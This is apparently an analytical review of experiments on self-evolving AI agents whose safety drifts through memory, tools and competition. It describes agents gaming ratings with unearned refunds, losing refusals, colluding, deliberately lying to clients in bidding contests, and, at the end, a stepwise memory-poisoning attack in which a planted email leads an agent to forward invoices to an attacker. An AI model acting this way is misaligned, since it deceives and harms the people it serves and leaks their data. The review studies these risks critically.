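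Here too, part of the change comes from the agent becoming more competent. In the household tests, 39% of the cases in which Claude turned unsafe happened mainly because experience had corrected the format of its output. Without that experience, the agent had failed to produce a valid command.

A real agent would probably also remember the times it refused. Zhao and colleagues tested this by adding 50 harmful tasks to the harmless ones. When the agent's memory included its refusals, the attack success rate rose much less, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks. When the memory contained only successful executions of the harmful tasks, safety got steadily worse. How much a memory weakens safety therefore depends on what the agent encounters and what it stores. The figures for purely harmless experience may not apply to an agent that regularly refuses requests.

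### When good ratings teach the wrong lesson

In other experiments by Shao and colleagues, bad behaviour did earn a better score. They tested deployment-time reward hacking through memory, where an agent repeats actions associated with high ratings in the past, even if those actions harm the customer or the business.

The 40 test cases covered sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each, the agent received a record of past actions and their success rates, with three examples of success and three of failure, followed by a new request. In one medical case, the record favoured reassuring the patient. The new patient had been shot, and the agent built on Gemini-2.5-Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

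Across seven models, agents made an unsafe choice in 71.8% of cases on average. Gemini-2.5-Pro did so most often and GPT-5 least often. Without the records in memory, no model made an unsafe choice, so the records caused the behaviour.

But the researchers had written those records by hand so that a bad action looked successful. In the service cases, the prompt also defined success as a customer satisfaction score of at least 90. The 71.8% therefore measures how easily a misleading history sways a model, not how often an agent would build up such a history on its own.

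A smaller experiment addressed that question. One copy of Qwen2.5-72B played customers with a problem or a question about store policy, another played the service agent, and an evaluator rated each reply. The agent stored its ratings and read them before the next conversation. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test requests. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted a refund for an unreasonable request and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings.

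This differs from the slow decline during self-training, perhaps because one training step changes the weights only slightly, whereas a new memory enters the prompt whole and can affect every later decision. The service agent also saw a success rate for each type of action. Suppose explanations have worked 70% of the time over 50 rounds, while the agent has tried one refund and got a high rating. Refunds now have a 100% success rate, and an agent that compares the rates but ignores the sample sizes will prefer refunds.

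The contrast between gradual and abrupt drift is tentative, though. Shao and colleagues drew smoothed curves through the self-training scores, which would make even a sudden drop look gradual. The collapse at round 60 comes from a single reported series, in which each test request counted for ten percentage points. Drift through memory also doesn't always depend on a particular incident. When Zhao and colleagues let agents update their memories as they worked, attack success rose sharply in the first stretch and then stayed high.

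It's also unclear how realistic the ratings were. Shao and colleagues print the evaluator's instructions for a sales case, which say to give a high score only if the salesperson lies about what a drone can do. If the evaluator in the service case was similarly biased, the researchers had built premise 2 into the simulation. Real customers may well rate an unearned refund highly, but this study doesn't establish that they do.

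### Reused tools and the ensemble step

In the tool experiments, Shao and colleagues tested whether an agent would write a small program for one job and then reuse it where it was dangerous. They prepared 25 pairs of tasks, each built around a known type of security flaw. In one pair, the agent first had to unpack an archive into a folder, so it wrote a tool and kept it. The next archive contained a file whose path led out of the folder and into the system's files. The tool followed the path and could overwrite a file the user never meant to touch.

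Across eight models, the second task went wrong in 65.5% of cases on average, ranging from 56% for Gemini-2.5-Pro, which also served as the judge, to 76% for GPT-4o. In roughly half of these failures the stored tool was flawed, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks.

The experiment didn't include a comparison with an agent that has no stored tools. Language models often write insecure code, so the same models might have made the same mistakes if they had written a new program for the second task. The experiment therefore shows that these agents accumulate insecure tools, but it doesn't show that keeping tools makes them less safe than they were before. There is also little sign that their values changed, because an agent that overlooks a flaw twice is careless in the same way both times.

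A few additional cases fit the idea of drift better. In one, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records. It later used the tool on medical records and left in ages and postal codes, which together can identify a patient. The reuse itself caused the harm, because the tool had been adequate for the customer records.

Shao and colleagues also asked six models to adopt software projects from the internet in which the researchers had hidden malicious code. The best model refused only 7.3% of the time. This kind of failure requires an attacker. The result also probably overstates how careless an agent would otherwise be, because the prompt told the models to rely mainly on each project's description and to consult the code only for reference.

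The last experiment changed the agent's workflow using AFlow, a search procedure that tries different arrangements of steps and keeps those that solve more programming problems. The search started with a single step, in which Qwen2.5-72B wrote an answer. After 20 rounds, the best workflow wrote three answers independently and used an ensemble step to pick one. On the 160 malware requests, the refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

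The ensemble step in this workflow tended to select the most detailed answer. In one case, it selected a program that connected to an attacker's server over one that only printed a message about doing so. Refusals lose in the same way because they contain no code. Nothing about the workflow looks dangerous, and writing several answers is a sensible way to catch programming errors.

A rough calculation suggests how strong this effect can be. Assume that each of the three answers has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal and that the ensemble step picks code whenever there is any. The final answer is then a refusal only when all three are. If the answers are independent, that happens with probability 0.363³, or 4.8%, close to the 5.6% observed. A model tends to give similar answers to the same request, so the real workflow should have kept somewhat more refusals than 4.8%, and other changes may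 have contributed. Still, the example shows how an agent can become much less safe while its underlying model behaves exactly as before.

Most of the fixes that Shao and colleagues tested were added warnings in the prompt, and none fully solved the problem.

### Newer models with a frozen copy for comparison

Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT 5.6 Luna, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.5 in September 2026, and paired each evolving agent with a copy that could not change. The agents worked as personal assistants for a fictional user, with access to email, calendars, health records and finances. The evolving agents could change their standing instructions, memory procedures or tools. They learned whether they had completed each task but never saw their safety scores, so their evolution was unconstrained in the sense used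 here.

In the headline result, evolved agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests (43.9%) while the frozen copies failed none, but the zero follows from how the researchers chose the tests. They started with tasks that a frozen agent had completed safely, then rewrote each task up to five times, looking for a version on which the evolved agent failed and the frozen one didn't. This is a good way to find examples of harmful change, but the resulting percentages are of little use for estimating how common such changes are.

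A fairer comparison includes every version of the tasks that the search tried. Evolved agents failed in 1,105 of 3,435 cases (32.2%), while the frozen copies failed in 833 (24.3%). This comparison is still biased against the evolved agents, because the search was designed to find versions that they would fail. Only the evolved agent failed in 514 cases, but only the frozen one failed in 242, so evolution also prevented some failures. The evolved agents completed more of the final tasks (47.2% compared with 35.7%), which gives developers a reason to use them despite the extra risk.

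In one example, an agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive information only if the user switched that option on, when it should have been the default. Other agents added rules beginning with "always" to their instructions and later followed them when they should have asked for permission. In the tests that the search found, agents that changed their tools failed most often, at 55.8%, compared with 38.8% for changes to instructions and 37.1% for changes to memory. GPT 5.6 Luna failed 30.0% of these tests and Kimi K2.5 failed 60.8%, although Kimi also judged all the answers and rewrote the tasks.

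Other groups have studied the same question. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) builds on the earlier work to test both memory and tool misevolution. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, found that safety fell substantially when agents' memories filled with biased entries, but they also included memories planted by attackers, so their results are only partly about ordinary experience. Results from several sets of models and tasks now support the finding that experience can make an agent less safe. The size of the effect varies greatly, and the fall of 45 percentage points in SE-Agent's refusal rate looks unusually large.

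### How experience can tip a trained preference

Han and colleagues use the term "alignment tipping" for an agent's self-reinforcing shift from the norms it learned in training to whatever its environment rewards. One of the two algorithms they use to study it is self-interested exploration, in which a single agent learns from a list of its own past decisions and rewards. The list starts empty and grows by one entry each round.

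Imitative strategy diffusion works the same way for a group. All the agents decide at once, and a shared history records what each one did and the reward it received. An agent can therefore learn that a breach is rewarded without trying it. This makes premise 3, that the agent can find the breach, much easier to meet. If each of eight agents independently has a 5% chance of trying something forbidden in a given round, there is a 34% chance that at least one will try it, and all eight will then see the result.

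### Giving up a useful tool

In the single-agent experiment, an agent could solve each mathematics problem by reasoning alone, which cost 0.2 units, or by writing and running code, which cost 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Han and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-4B with DPO and GRPO to favour the coding tool. They then gave each model up to five easy problems, one per round, before testing it on 157 hard ones.

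| Model | Tool use on hard problems, after 0 and 5 easy ones | Accuracy on hard problems, after 0 and 5 easy ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, no extra training | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |

The GRPO model's tool use fell from 90 of the hard problems to 27. Both trained models lost more tool use than the untrained one, so training had not protected the preference well. Han and colleagues also report that the trained models ended up less accurate than the untrained one, but with 157 problems and one run per model, the final gaps of one and five points could easily be chance.

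Whether the agents were wrong to drop the tool depends on what it was worth. Let the tool raise the chance of a correct answer by g, and let a correct answer earn R. Using the tool costs 0.5 more than reasoning alone, so it pays when

g × R > 0.5

On an easy problem, where R is 1.2, the tool has to add about 42 percentage points of accuracy to be worth using. The researchers had picked easy problems that the untrained model consistently solved without the tool, so it couldn't add that much, and skipping it was the right decision. On a hard problem, where R is 5, the tool has to add only 10 points.

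The GRPO model used the tool 40 percentage points less often and lost 14 points of accuracy. If the whole loss came from using the tool less, each use raised the chance of a correct answer by roughly 35 points, well above the 10 needed to make using it worthwhile. The agent saved an average of 0.20 units per hard problem by using the tool less, but lost 0.70 from the drop in accuracy.

However, a sample prompt in the study's appendix gives a reward of only 1.2 for a hard olympiad problem. If the agents saw that figure during the test, their lower accuracy reduced their reward by 0.17 units per problem, slightly less than the 0.20 they saved by dropping the tool. Dropping it would then have been roughly the right choice even on hard problems, and the same prompt included an instruction to choose the strategy with the highest expected reward.

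Judging by the figures in the main text, the agents made a mistake, though it was more a mistake of competence than of values. They had only seen easy problems, the prompt required them to draw at least one lesson from their experience, and they applied the lesson too widely. Including some hard problems in their history might have corrected the error, but Han and colleagues didn't test this.

### Collusion that spreads when it pays

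The group experiment is more directly about values. Eight agents decide at the same time whether to collude. Each colluder's capital is multiplied by 1.2 if enough agents collude and by 0.8 if too few do. An agent that stays out keeps what it has. Han and colleagues used 350 example decisions to train versions of Qwen3-8B not to collude, then let the agents play three rounds.

If p is the chance that collusion succeeds, a colluder's capital changes on average by a factor of

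1.2p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 + 0.4p

This is greater than 1 when p is above 50%. How likely success is depends on the others. When four colluders are needed, at least three of an agent's seven companions have to join it. If each companion colludes independently with the same probability, one can work out how high that probability must be for collusion to break even:

| Colluders needed | Probability of colluding, per companion, at which joining breaks even | What happened over three rounds |
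|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | collusion increased |
| 4 | 36% | collusion increased |
| 6 | 64% | collusion declined, often to almost nothing |
| 8 | 91% | collusion declined, often to almost nothing |

One would expect this pattern from agents that respond to incentives. Early wins persuaded more agents to join when success was easy, while early losses put them off when it was hard. The agents then went back to the behaviour that training had favoured, though probably for financial reasons.

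Training reduced collusion at the start. When four colluders were needed, 76.8% of the untrained agents colluded, compared with 57.1% after DPO and 35.7% after GRPO. The GRPO figure is very close to the break-even point of 36%, so small chance differences in the first round could move the group toward or away from collusion. In one game that Han and colleagues describe, five of the eight GRPO agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. Agents that had been cautious at first cited the number of others who had joined.

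The researchers also varied the rewards. If success gains k times as much as failure loses, colluding has a positive expected return when p, the chance that enough others collude, is above 1/(1 + k). When six colluders were needed, collusion increased among the untrained agents only at the highest reward, where k was 4 and the break-even chance was 20%. At the next highest reward, k was 2 and the break-even chance was 33%. If each companion were as likely to collude as not, the chance of finding the five others needed would be 23%, which falls between the two. The agents' real expectations are unknown, but this match gives some further support to the idea that they were weighing risk against reward.

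The appendix again describes somewhat different rules, under which successful collusion increases every agent's capital, including that of agents who stayed out. An agent would then gain by joining only if its decision pushed the group over the threshold. In the game above, the three cautious agents would already have received the full reward in the first round without taking any risk, so they would have had no financial reason to join later. If the agents played by those rules, the spread of collusion to all eight looks more like conformity than a response to reward. The two explanations call for different remedies, since penalties would do less to stop agents that copy the majority.

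It is also doubtful that the agents did anything wrong. In the sample prompt, they choose whether to "invest" in a shared pool or "keep money", and when enough of them invest, they receive a message congratulating them on successful cooperation. Nobody outside the group loses anything. The norm against collusion existed only in the training examples, and the agents had no way to see a purpose behind it. As with the coding tool, experience overrode a lightly trained preference. A norm against cheating customers, which a model has seen in many forms and can give reasons for, might be harder to override.

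### A trained role that held

In one experiment, training did hold up. Han and colleagues had eight agents bargain over a number, such as a city's night-time noise limit. Agents representing bars were supposed to push it up, and those representing residents to push it down. In each of six rounds, every agent proposed a value and scored the others' proposals, and the number then moved toward the higher-scoring proposals. An agent broke its role if its proposal failed to move in its assigned direction.

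Feedback rewarded agents for moving with the group. Each agent's score was the actual change divided by the change it had proposed, kept between −1 and 1. Suppose a noise limit falls from 60 decibels to 58. A bar-owner agent that had proposed 64 gets −2/4, or −0.5. If it had proposed 57 and the limit had still ended at 58, it would have got −2/−3, or about 0.67. An agent in a small minority will often have to choose between opposing the group and getting a positive score.

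Agents broke their roles more often when one side heavily outnumbered the other. Violations rose over the rounds for the untrained Qwen3-4B and for GPT-4.1-mini, and GPT-4.1 also got worse in some unbalanced groups. The GPT models tended to keep to their roles at first and start breaking them from about the third round. The model trained with DPO kept violations low throughout, even though it received the same kind of feedback. This result fits poorly with Han and colleagues' general conclusion that current training methods offer limited protection.

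Violations here are also mild. A bar owner who accepts a lower noise limit after hearing from the residents may be compromising, and even a proposal to leave the limit unchanged counted against the agent. One of the measures exaggerates the problem further because it counts a whole negotiation as a failure if any agent breaks its role even once. Eight agents make 48 proposals over six rounds, so if each proposal had an independent 1% chance of breaking role, 38% of negotiations would count as failures.

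The training data may explain why the result differed from the collusion game. For the bargaining model, Han and colleagues collected examples from complete negotiations, including later rounds in which agents had already received discouraging feedback. The model was therefore trained to keep to its role under the kind of pressure it would face in the test. For the collusion game, they trained on individual decisions. The bargaining agents' prompts also stated their role in every round, whereas the sample collusion prompt contained no rule against colluding. Either difference could explain why one preference lasted and the other didn't, and the experiments don't separate their effects.

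## Deception among agents that compete for a client

False promises to a client do more harm than the mild breaches in the collusion and bargaining games. Ying and colleagues (March 2026) ran the main experiment on whether agents competing for work learn to make such promises.

### The Bidding Arena

The Bidding Arena simulation has 50 scenarios. Each has a public description of what the client wants and a private profile of each bidder's true costs, skills and limits. The researchers designed the profiles to give bidders a reason to misrepresent themselves, as they did for the two developers in the clothing-shop contest.

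GPT-4o plays the client. It judges whether the bidders promise to meet the requirements, how good each offer is and how trustworthy the bidders sound, but it can't check their claims. The contest ends before a late delivery could be discovered, so bidders are never penalized for lying. Another copy of GPT-4o acts as an auditor, which compares each statement with the bidder's private profile and lists the false claims. Two human experts reviewed 50 sessions and agreed with the client's choice 96% of the time. They also mostly agreed with the auditor about which statements were deceptive, so its counts seem fairly reliable.

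Six models served as bidders: GPT-5, Grok and Gemini, which reason before they answer, and Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, which don't. After bidding, the agent reflects on the result and rewrites its textual policy, while its rival doesn't change. Ying and colleagues compared the agent before and after this update on four measures:

- Win rate is the share of sessions in which the client picks the agent.
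- Deception rate is the share of sessions in which the agent makes at least one false claim.
- Deception intensity is the average number of false claims per session.
- Deception density is the share of the agent's turns that contain a false claim.

If an agent makes five statements, with two false claims in the first and one in the fourth, the session counts as deceptive, with an intensity of 3 and a density of 40%.

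### More wins and more lies

These are the results when the instructions didn't mention lying:

| Model | Win rate | Deception rate | False claims per session | Deceptive turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 3.5 → 3.9 | 64% → 78% |
| Grok | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 3.3 → 3.6 | 36% → 48% |
| Gemini | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 3.1 → 3.5 | 54% → 70% |
| Qwen | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 3.6 → 3.7 | 52% → 68% |
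| DeepSeek | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 3.0 → 3.4 | 40% → 60% |
| Kimi | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 3.5 → 3.8 | 44% → 56% |

All six models lied in more of their turns after the update, 63% on average compared with 48% before. This is the study's best evidence of drift, because nobody had told these agents that they could lie. But at least 84% of sessions already contained a lie before any agent had evolved, so the experiment can't show how an honest agent would change.

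Ying and colleagues also ran the contests with explicit permission to misrepresent. Their figures show the difference between the two settings narrowing after evolution, although they conclude that it vanishes. Agents with permission lied in 18 percentage points more of their turns before the update and 13 points more afterwards. But after a single rewrite, agents without permission lied in 63% of their turns, close to the 67% at which agents with permission had started.

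It is less clear that lying caused the wins. The average win rate rose from 6% to 37%, while the number of false claims per session rose by only about 10%. DeepSeek had the largest increase in deceptive turns and the smallest increase in wins. The agents may have learned to write better pitches in general, for instance by addressing the client's requirements one by one, while lying slightly more often. Researchers could test this by removing the false claims from the evolved pitches and showing the edited pitches to the client.

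### Figures that don't fit together

The win rates before the update are suspiciously low. They match the results of the single-turn contests, in which two bidders each write one pitch and the client has to name a winner, so the two bidders' win rates should add up to 100%. With lying permitted, the first bidder's win rate averages 7% across the six models and the second bidder's 3%, which leaves about nine contests in ten with no recorded winner. For Kimi, both rates are zero.

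Perhaps the client could reject both bids. If so, much of the rise in win rates might come from persuading the client to hire anyone at all, which is a different skill from beating a rival.

A related problem is that the deception figures don't fit the five-turn sessions given in the study's description of the algorithm. After evolving with permission to lie, GPT-5 lied in 86% of its turns. Over five turns, that is an average of 4.3 deceptive turns, each with at least one false claim, but the reported average is 3.84 false claims per session. The sessions can't have had only one turn either, because deception density (the share of turns with a lie) would then equal deception rate (the share of sessions with a lie). For GPT-5 before the update, the two are 64% and 94%. Sessions of two to four turns would fit the definitions.

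If the format changed between the two measurements, that could have affected the results. Ying and colleagues separately tested debates in which the bidders answered each other over several turns. The second bidder won between 20% and 94% of these debates, far more than with single pitches, so a longer exchange could raise win rates without any evolution. The longer exchange seems to have had little effect on lying, however. Without permission, the second bidder lied in 51% of its turns in debates and 49% in single pitches, well below the 63% that the evolved agents reached. The increase in deception therefore looks more reliable than the increase in wins.

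### Advice to lie and advice to be honest

In a smaller test, Ying and colleagues tried to steer the rewriting, using Gemini, Qwen and Kimi in ten scenarios with three runs each. Neutral evolution let the agent adjust its strategy as it saw fit. Deception-guided evolution added advice to win at all costs and treat ethics as secondary. Honesty-guided evolution added advice not to lie, because being caught would ruin the agent's reputation.

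The honesty-guided agents continued to lie in about 40% of their turns. Their standing instructions still allowed them to misrepresent themselves, and nobody in the simulation could catch them or damage their reputation. After honesty-guided evolution, Gemini won every bid, even though it lied in about half as many turns as it did after neutral evolution (82%). Kimi lied in 70% of its turns after deception-guided evolution and won 90% of its bids.

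Among agents given honest advice, deception intensity rose to between 5.3 and 5.4 for Gemini and Kimi, compared with about 3.7 after neutral evolution. Ying and colleagues explain this by saying that honesty needs more intense rhetoric to win. But they define intensity as the number of false claims, so by their measure the agents given honest advice made more false claims than the neutral ones, and in fewer turns. Either the advice failed badly or the measure counted something other than false claims. In both cases, the experiment didn't test an honest strategy, so it can't show that honesty loses.

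The claim that deception transfers better to new situations has the same weakness. The researchers tested strategies that agents had evolved in one scenario in nine others. Agents that hadn't evolved won between 11% and 22% of these contests. Gemini and Qwen won all of them with deception-guided strategies, and Qwen won 67% with an honesty-guided strategy. Ying and colleagues describe the 67% as weak generalisation, although it is at least three times the starting rate. If each new scenario counts once, two equally good strategies would also produce a gap between nine wins and six by chance about one time in five.

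The study's strongest claim is that deception emerges as an evolutionarily stable strategy. Testing this would require a population of deceptive bidders, a few honest newcomers and enough rounds to see whether the newcomers die out. Ying and colleagues updated only one bidder, once, and never introduced honest newcomers. The closest case was Gemini with its honest advice, which beat deceptive rivals every time while lying in fewer turns. Because Gemini still lied, that result can't settle the question, but it hardly supports the claim that deception is stable.

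### How agents describe their own lies

Many false statements by language models are errors, so Ying and colleagues read the agents' reflections to see whether the lies were deliberate. After neutral evolution, Gemini explicitly chose to deceive in 80% of turns and Qwen in 60%. The agents also judged their own statements, and after either neutral or honesty-guided evolution, they acknowledged every lie the auditor had found. Most of the lying therefore seems to have been deliberate.

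After deception-guided evolution, Gemini acknowledged only 67% of its lies and Qwen 70%, though neither ever labelled an honest statement as deceptive. Ying and colleagues interpret this as self-deception. A simpler explanation is that agents told to deceive at all costs also lied in their self-assessments. Alternatively, they might have stopped counting an authorised tactic as deception. The result has little bearing on unconstrained self-evolution, because the neutral path, which matches it most closely, showed no such loss of awareness.

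The study's examples of rationalisation come from agents that admitted to deceiving. Gemini called its lie a necessary strategic move, Kimi spoke of bluffing, and Qwen blamed its instructions, which did permit misrepresentation. These excuses could matter because an agent that writes "bluffing is standard practice" into its textual policy gives its next version a reason to lie. But a model's stated motives may not be what produced its behaviour, so the examples are weak evidence about how the agents came to lie.

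### Competing for an audience

Competition can also change a model's weights. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material. For each of 1,024 items per task, a model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them.

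El and Zou then used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to produce the version that most of the audience preferred. In text feedback, it also learns to predict what each member of the audience thought of the two versions. The researchers tested the trained models on 1,024 new items per task and had GPT-4o look for misconduct. These are the shares of texts that it flagged, before and after training with text feedback:

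| Measure | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populism in elections | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Misconduct increased in nine of the ten cases. In one, the trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. In another, it reported the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78.

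The relative increases sound more dramatic than the absolute ones. El and Zou report a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. Their abstract also combines results from different experiments. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure is for Llama with rejection fine-tuning, where misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation and populism. The social media figures all come from one model and method.

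The lies that GPT-4o found can't account for most of the success. Llama with text feedback won 55.9% of sales contests against its untrained version, 5.9 percentage points above an even split. GPT-4o flagged only 2.6% of Llama's pitches, so even if every flagged pitch won solely because of its false claim, those claims would explain less than half of the gain. Misrepresentation looks more like a side effect of learning to please the audience than the main way to win.

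The measures are also rough. The test for disinformation checked for numbers that weren't in the source, and the test for populism checked for phrases such as "take back". When El and Zou repeated the study with an audience described only by age, sex, education, location and income, misrepresentation and populism rose again. Disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. The models still won more often, so not every kind of misconduct increases with success.

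The study also had real people choose between pitches from Llama before and after training. They preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). This supports the claim that persuasion learned from simulated customers works on human ones, but El and Zou didn't check whether people preferred the false pitches in particular. They also note that real users could use outside knowledge to punish fabrications, which might reduce the problem.

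At first, these models lied much less often than those in the Bidding Arena. The tasks probably explain some of the difference. A seller can describe a watch case honestly and still sell it, but a developer who admits to needing 21 days has already failed a requirement. Agents may lie mostly when the truth would lose them the contest, and Ying and colleagues built that conflict between honesty and winning into their scenarios.

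### Sellers with a reputation to lose

Neither study made agents worse off later for lying. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did so in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, using a simulated marketplace where agents wrote listings for products from real catalogues. Each seller saw some of its product's true features and could add others. Sellers had an incentive to lie, because simulated buyers preferred a listing with one invented feature at least 80% of the time.

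Telling the sellers to be honest had little effect. Even with that instruction, between 63% and 80% of the features they added under competitive pressure were false. Of the six wordings tested, only a warning about losing reputation made a large difference. Under pressure to win at all costs, the warning reduced fabrication to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, but the two open models, Gemma and Llama, stayed at 81% and 72%.

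The platform in this market doesn't know which claims are false and sees only complaints, some of them mistaken. It lowers a seller's reputation by

P = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

where r is the seller's current reputation between 0 and 1, D is its complaint rate, and c sets the overall strength. The allowance τ, about 7.5%, protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. With λ at about 3.6, a seller with a 20% complaint rate loses 0.125c if its reputation is zero and 0.575c if its reputation is perfect. Yang and colleagues punish trusted sellers more because they assume that buyers check those sellers' claims less and so complain less often about each lie. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a strong flat penalty.

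The penalty alone barely changed how much the sellers fabricated. They became more honest only when each fall in reputation was followed by a short reminder to watch their reputation and sales and reconsider whatever might have hurt them. Compared with sellers that faced no penalty and received a neutral prompt to reflect, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two open models and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. Sellers started lying again once their reputation recovered unless they had a lasting memory of the lesson, in which case fabrication stayed at about 20% for Llama and 16% for Gemma.

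Yang and colleagues conclude that the sellers became honest out of self-interest, but also report that showing the reminder in every round made sellers honest even when they lost nothing by lying. The reminder's wording alone can therefore produce honesty, so it's hard to tell how much the loss of sales added. The experiment does show that an agent may learn nothing from losing sales if it doesn't connect the loss with its own lies. An agent that reflects on every result, like the junior bidder, might make the connection without a reminder.

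### Deposits that buyers can claim

Another approach is to make each lie immediately expensive. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o agents bought and sold high- and low-quality goods at fixed prices. Sellers earned $4 for honestly selling a high-quality product and $6 for passing off a low-quality one as high-quality. Buyers discovered the true quality after buying and could then rate the seller.

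In some runs, sellers could also attach a warrant, which is a deposit that the buyer receives if the claim turns out to be false. For a product advertised as high-quality, the deposit was $8, and challenging the claim cost the buyer $1. If buyers challenge false claims with probability q, a lie under warrant earns the seller

6 − 8q

on average. Honesty, at $4, pays better as soon as q is above 25%. A cheated buyer gains $7 by challenging, so the threshold should be easy to reach.

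With ratings alone, an average of 45.8 sales per run were counterfeit, or 13% of all sales. With warrants available, the average fell to 14.0, or 3%, and both buyers and sellers were better off. Results varied widely, and there were only five runs of each kind, but the difference is large.

Lei and colleagues also asked sellers about their plans in the market without warrants. Every seller intended to exploit the end of the game, when a bad rating would no longer matter, and 63% considered starting again under a new identity. The questions may have suggested some of these plans, but the plans exploit real weaknesses of rating systems. A deposit deters deception even in the last round, because a dishonest seller loses it regardless of its reputation.

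Warrants worked less well when messages about a price war put the sellers under pressure. Counterfeit sales averaged 8.0 with warrants and 9.8 without them. Lei and colleagues suggest that a price war reduces the profit from honest sales, but the platform set the prices in their simulation, so the payoffs should have stayed the same. The sellers may have responded to the messages rather than to their actual incentives. They also cheated much less in all the pressure tests than in the original market, even without warrants. The sellers could talk to each other only in the pressure tests, which may have made them more honest, but the study doesn't isolate this effect.

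### Clients who keep coming back

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), simulated clients often stayed with experts who had cheated them, though they could have switched to others. GPT-5.1 played four experts and four clients, who dealt with each other for 16 rounds. Each client had a big or a small problem and couldn't tell which. An expensive treatment cost the expert 6 and solved either problem, while a cheap one cost 2 and solved only a small problem. An expert could therefore save 4 by giving the cheap treatment to a client with a big problem, who would pay and get nothing in return.

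Erlei and Meub varied what the instructions told the experts to care about. They also ran some markets in which clients could verify which treatment they had received, so that an expert couldn't charge for the expensive one after giving the cheap one. These are the results when clients could recognise experts from earlier rounds:

| Expert's aim | Big problems given the cheap treatment, without and with verification | Expert's profit per round, without and with verification |
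|---|---|---|
| None stated | 87%, 99% | 2.17, 0.87 |
| Own profit | 100%, 100% | 1.57, 0.85 |
| Fairness between expert and client | 5%, 2% | 0.93, 1.15 |
| Highest joint profit | 3%, 13% | −1.06, 0.37 |

Experts that cared only about profit cheated at every opportunity, even though their clients could recognise them. Clients chose mainly by price and kept returning to cheap experts that cheated them. Without verification, clients of these experts earned less in total than they would have by staying out of the market. In an earlier experiment with people under nearly the same rules, experts undertreated 64% of big problems without verification and 36% with it. Verification seems to have helped human clients much more than it helped these agents.

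The experts stayed honest for all 16 rounds when their aim included the client's welfare. Without verification, they earned less than the selfish experts or even lost money. With verification, experts that aimed for fairness earned more than the selfish ones, so a procedure that kept the highest earners in such a market might keep the fair experts. This is untested, because all four experts in a market always had the same aim, so fair and selfish experts never competed for the same clients.

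These results seem to conflict with the marketplace of Yang and colleagues, where telling agents to be honest mostly failed. But Yang and colleagues added an honesty rule to the goal of winning sales, while Erlei and Meub replaced the goal itself. Replacing the goal may be more effective, although the tasks and models also differed. The experts also received their goal again in every round and could not edit it. A self-evolving agent that rewrites its own textual policy could weaken or delete such a goal after a few losses, and none of these experiments tested whether it would.

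## Hostile parties who shape what an agent learns

An attacker can go further than a rival bidder by planting the experience that an agent learns from. Because a self-evolving agent keeps what it learns, a manipulation that would otherwise end with the task can affect later tasks.

### How a false lesson returns

Planted material can reach an agent in several ways. The agent turns some of the web pages, emails and documents it reads into memories. It may copy skills (saved instructions or programs for recurring jobs) from a public library. Customers who rate it could deliberately praise the wrong behaviour. When several agents learn from a shared history, as in Han and colleagues' collusion game, one hostile participant can supply examples to all of them.

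Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, give the example of an email which falsely claims that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice. An agent with memory might go through these steps:

1. The agent reads the email while summarising the user's inbox.
2. When the task ends, its memory system condenses what happened and saves the claim as one of the user's preferences. The saved version may no longer show that the claim came from a stranger.
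3. Weeks later, the user asks the agent to send an invoice. The memory system searches for entries that resemble the request and adds this one to the prompt.
4. The agent sends a copy to the attacker's address and saves a record of what it did. That record looks like a precedent, so deleting the original entry may not end the problem.

The survey by Chen and colleagues distinguishes permission to store an item from "activation authority", which is permission for that item to influence a later action. In this case, the harm began when the agent treated a record of a stranger's email as the user's own instruction.

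Even an entry that rarely comes up is likely to matter eventually. If the agent retrieves and uses it in a share p of tasks, and tasks are independent, the chance of at least one use in n tasks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

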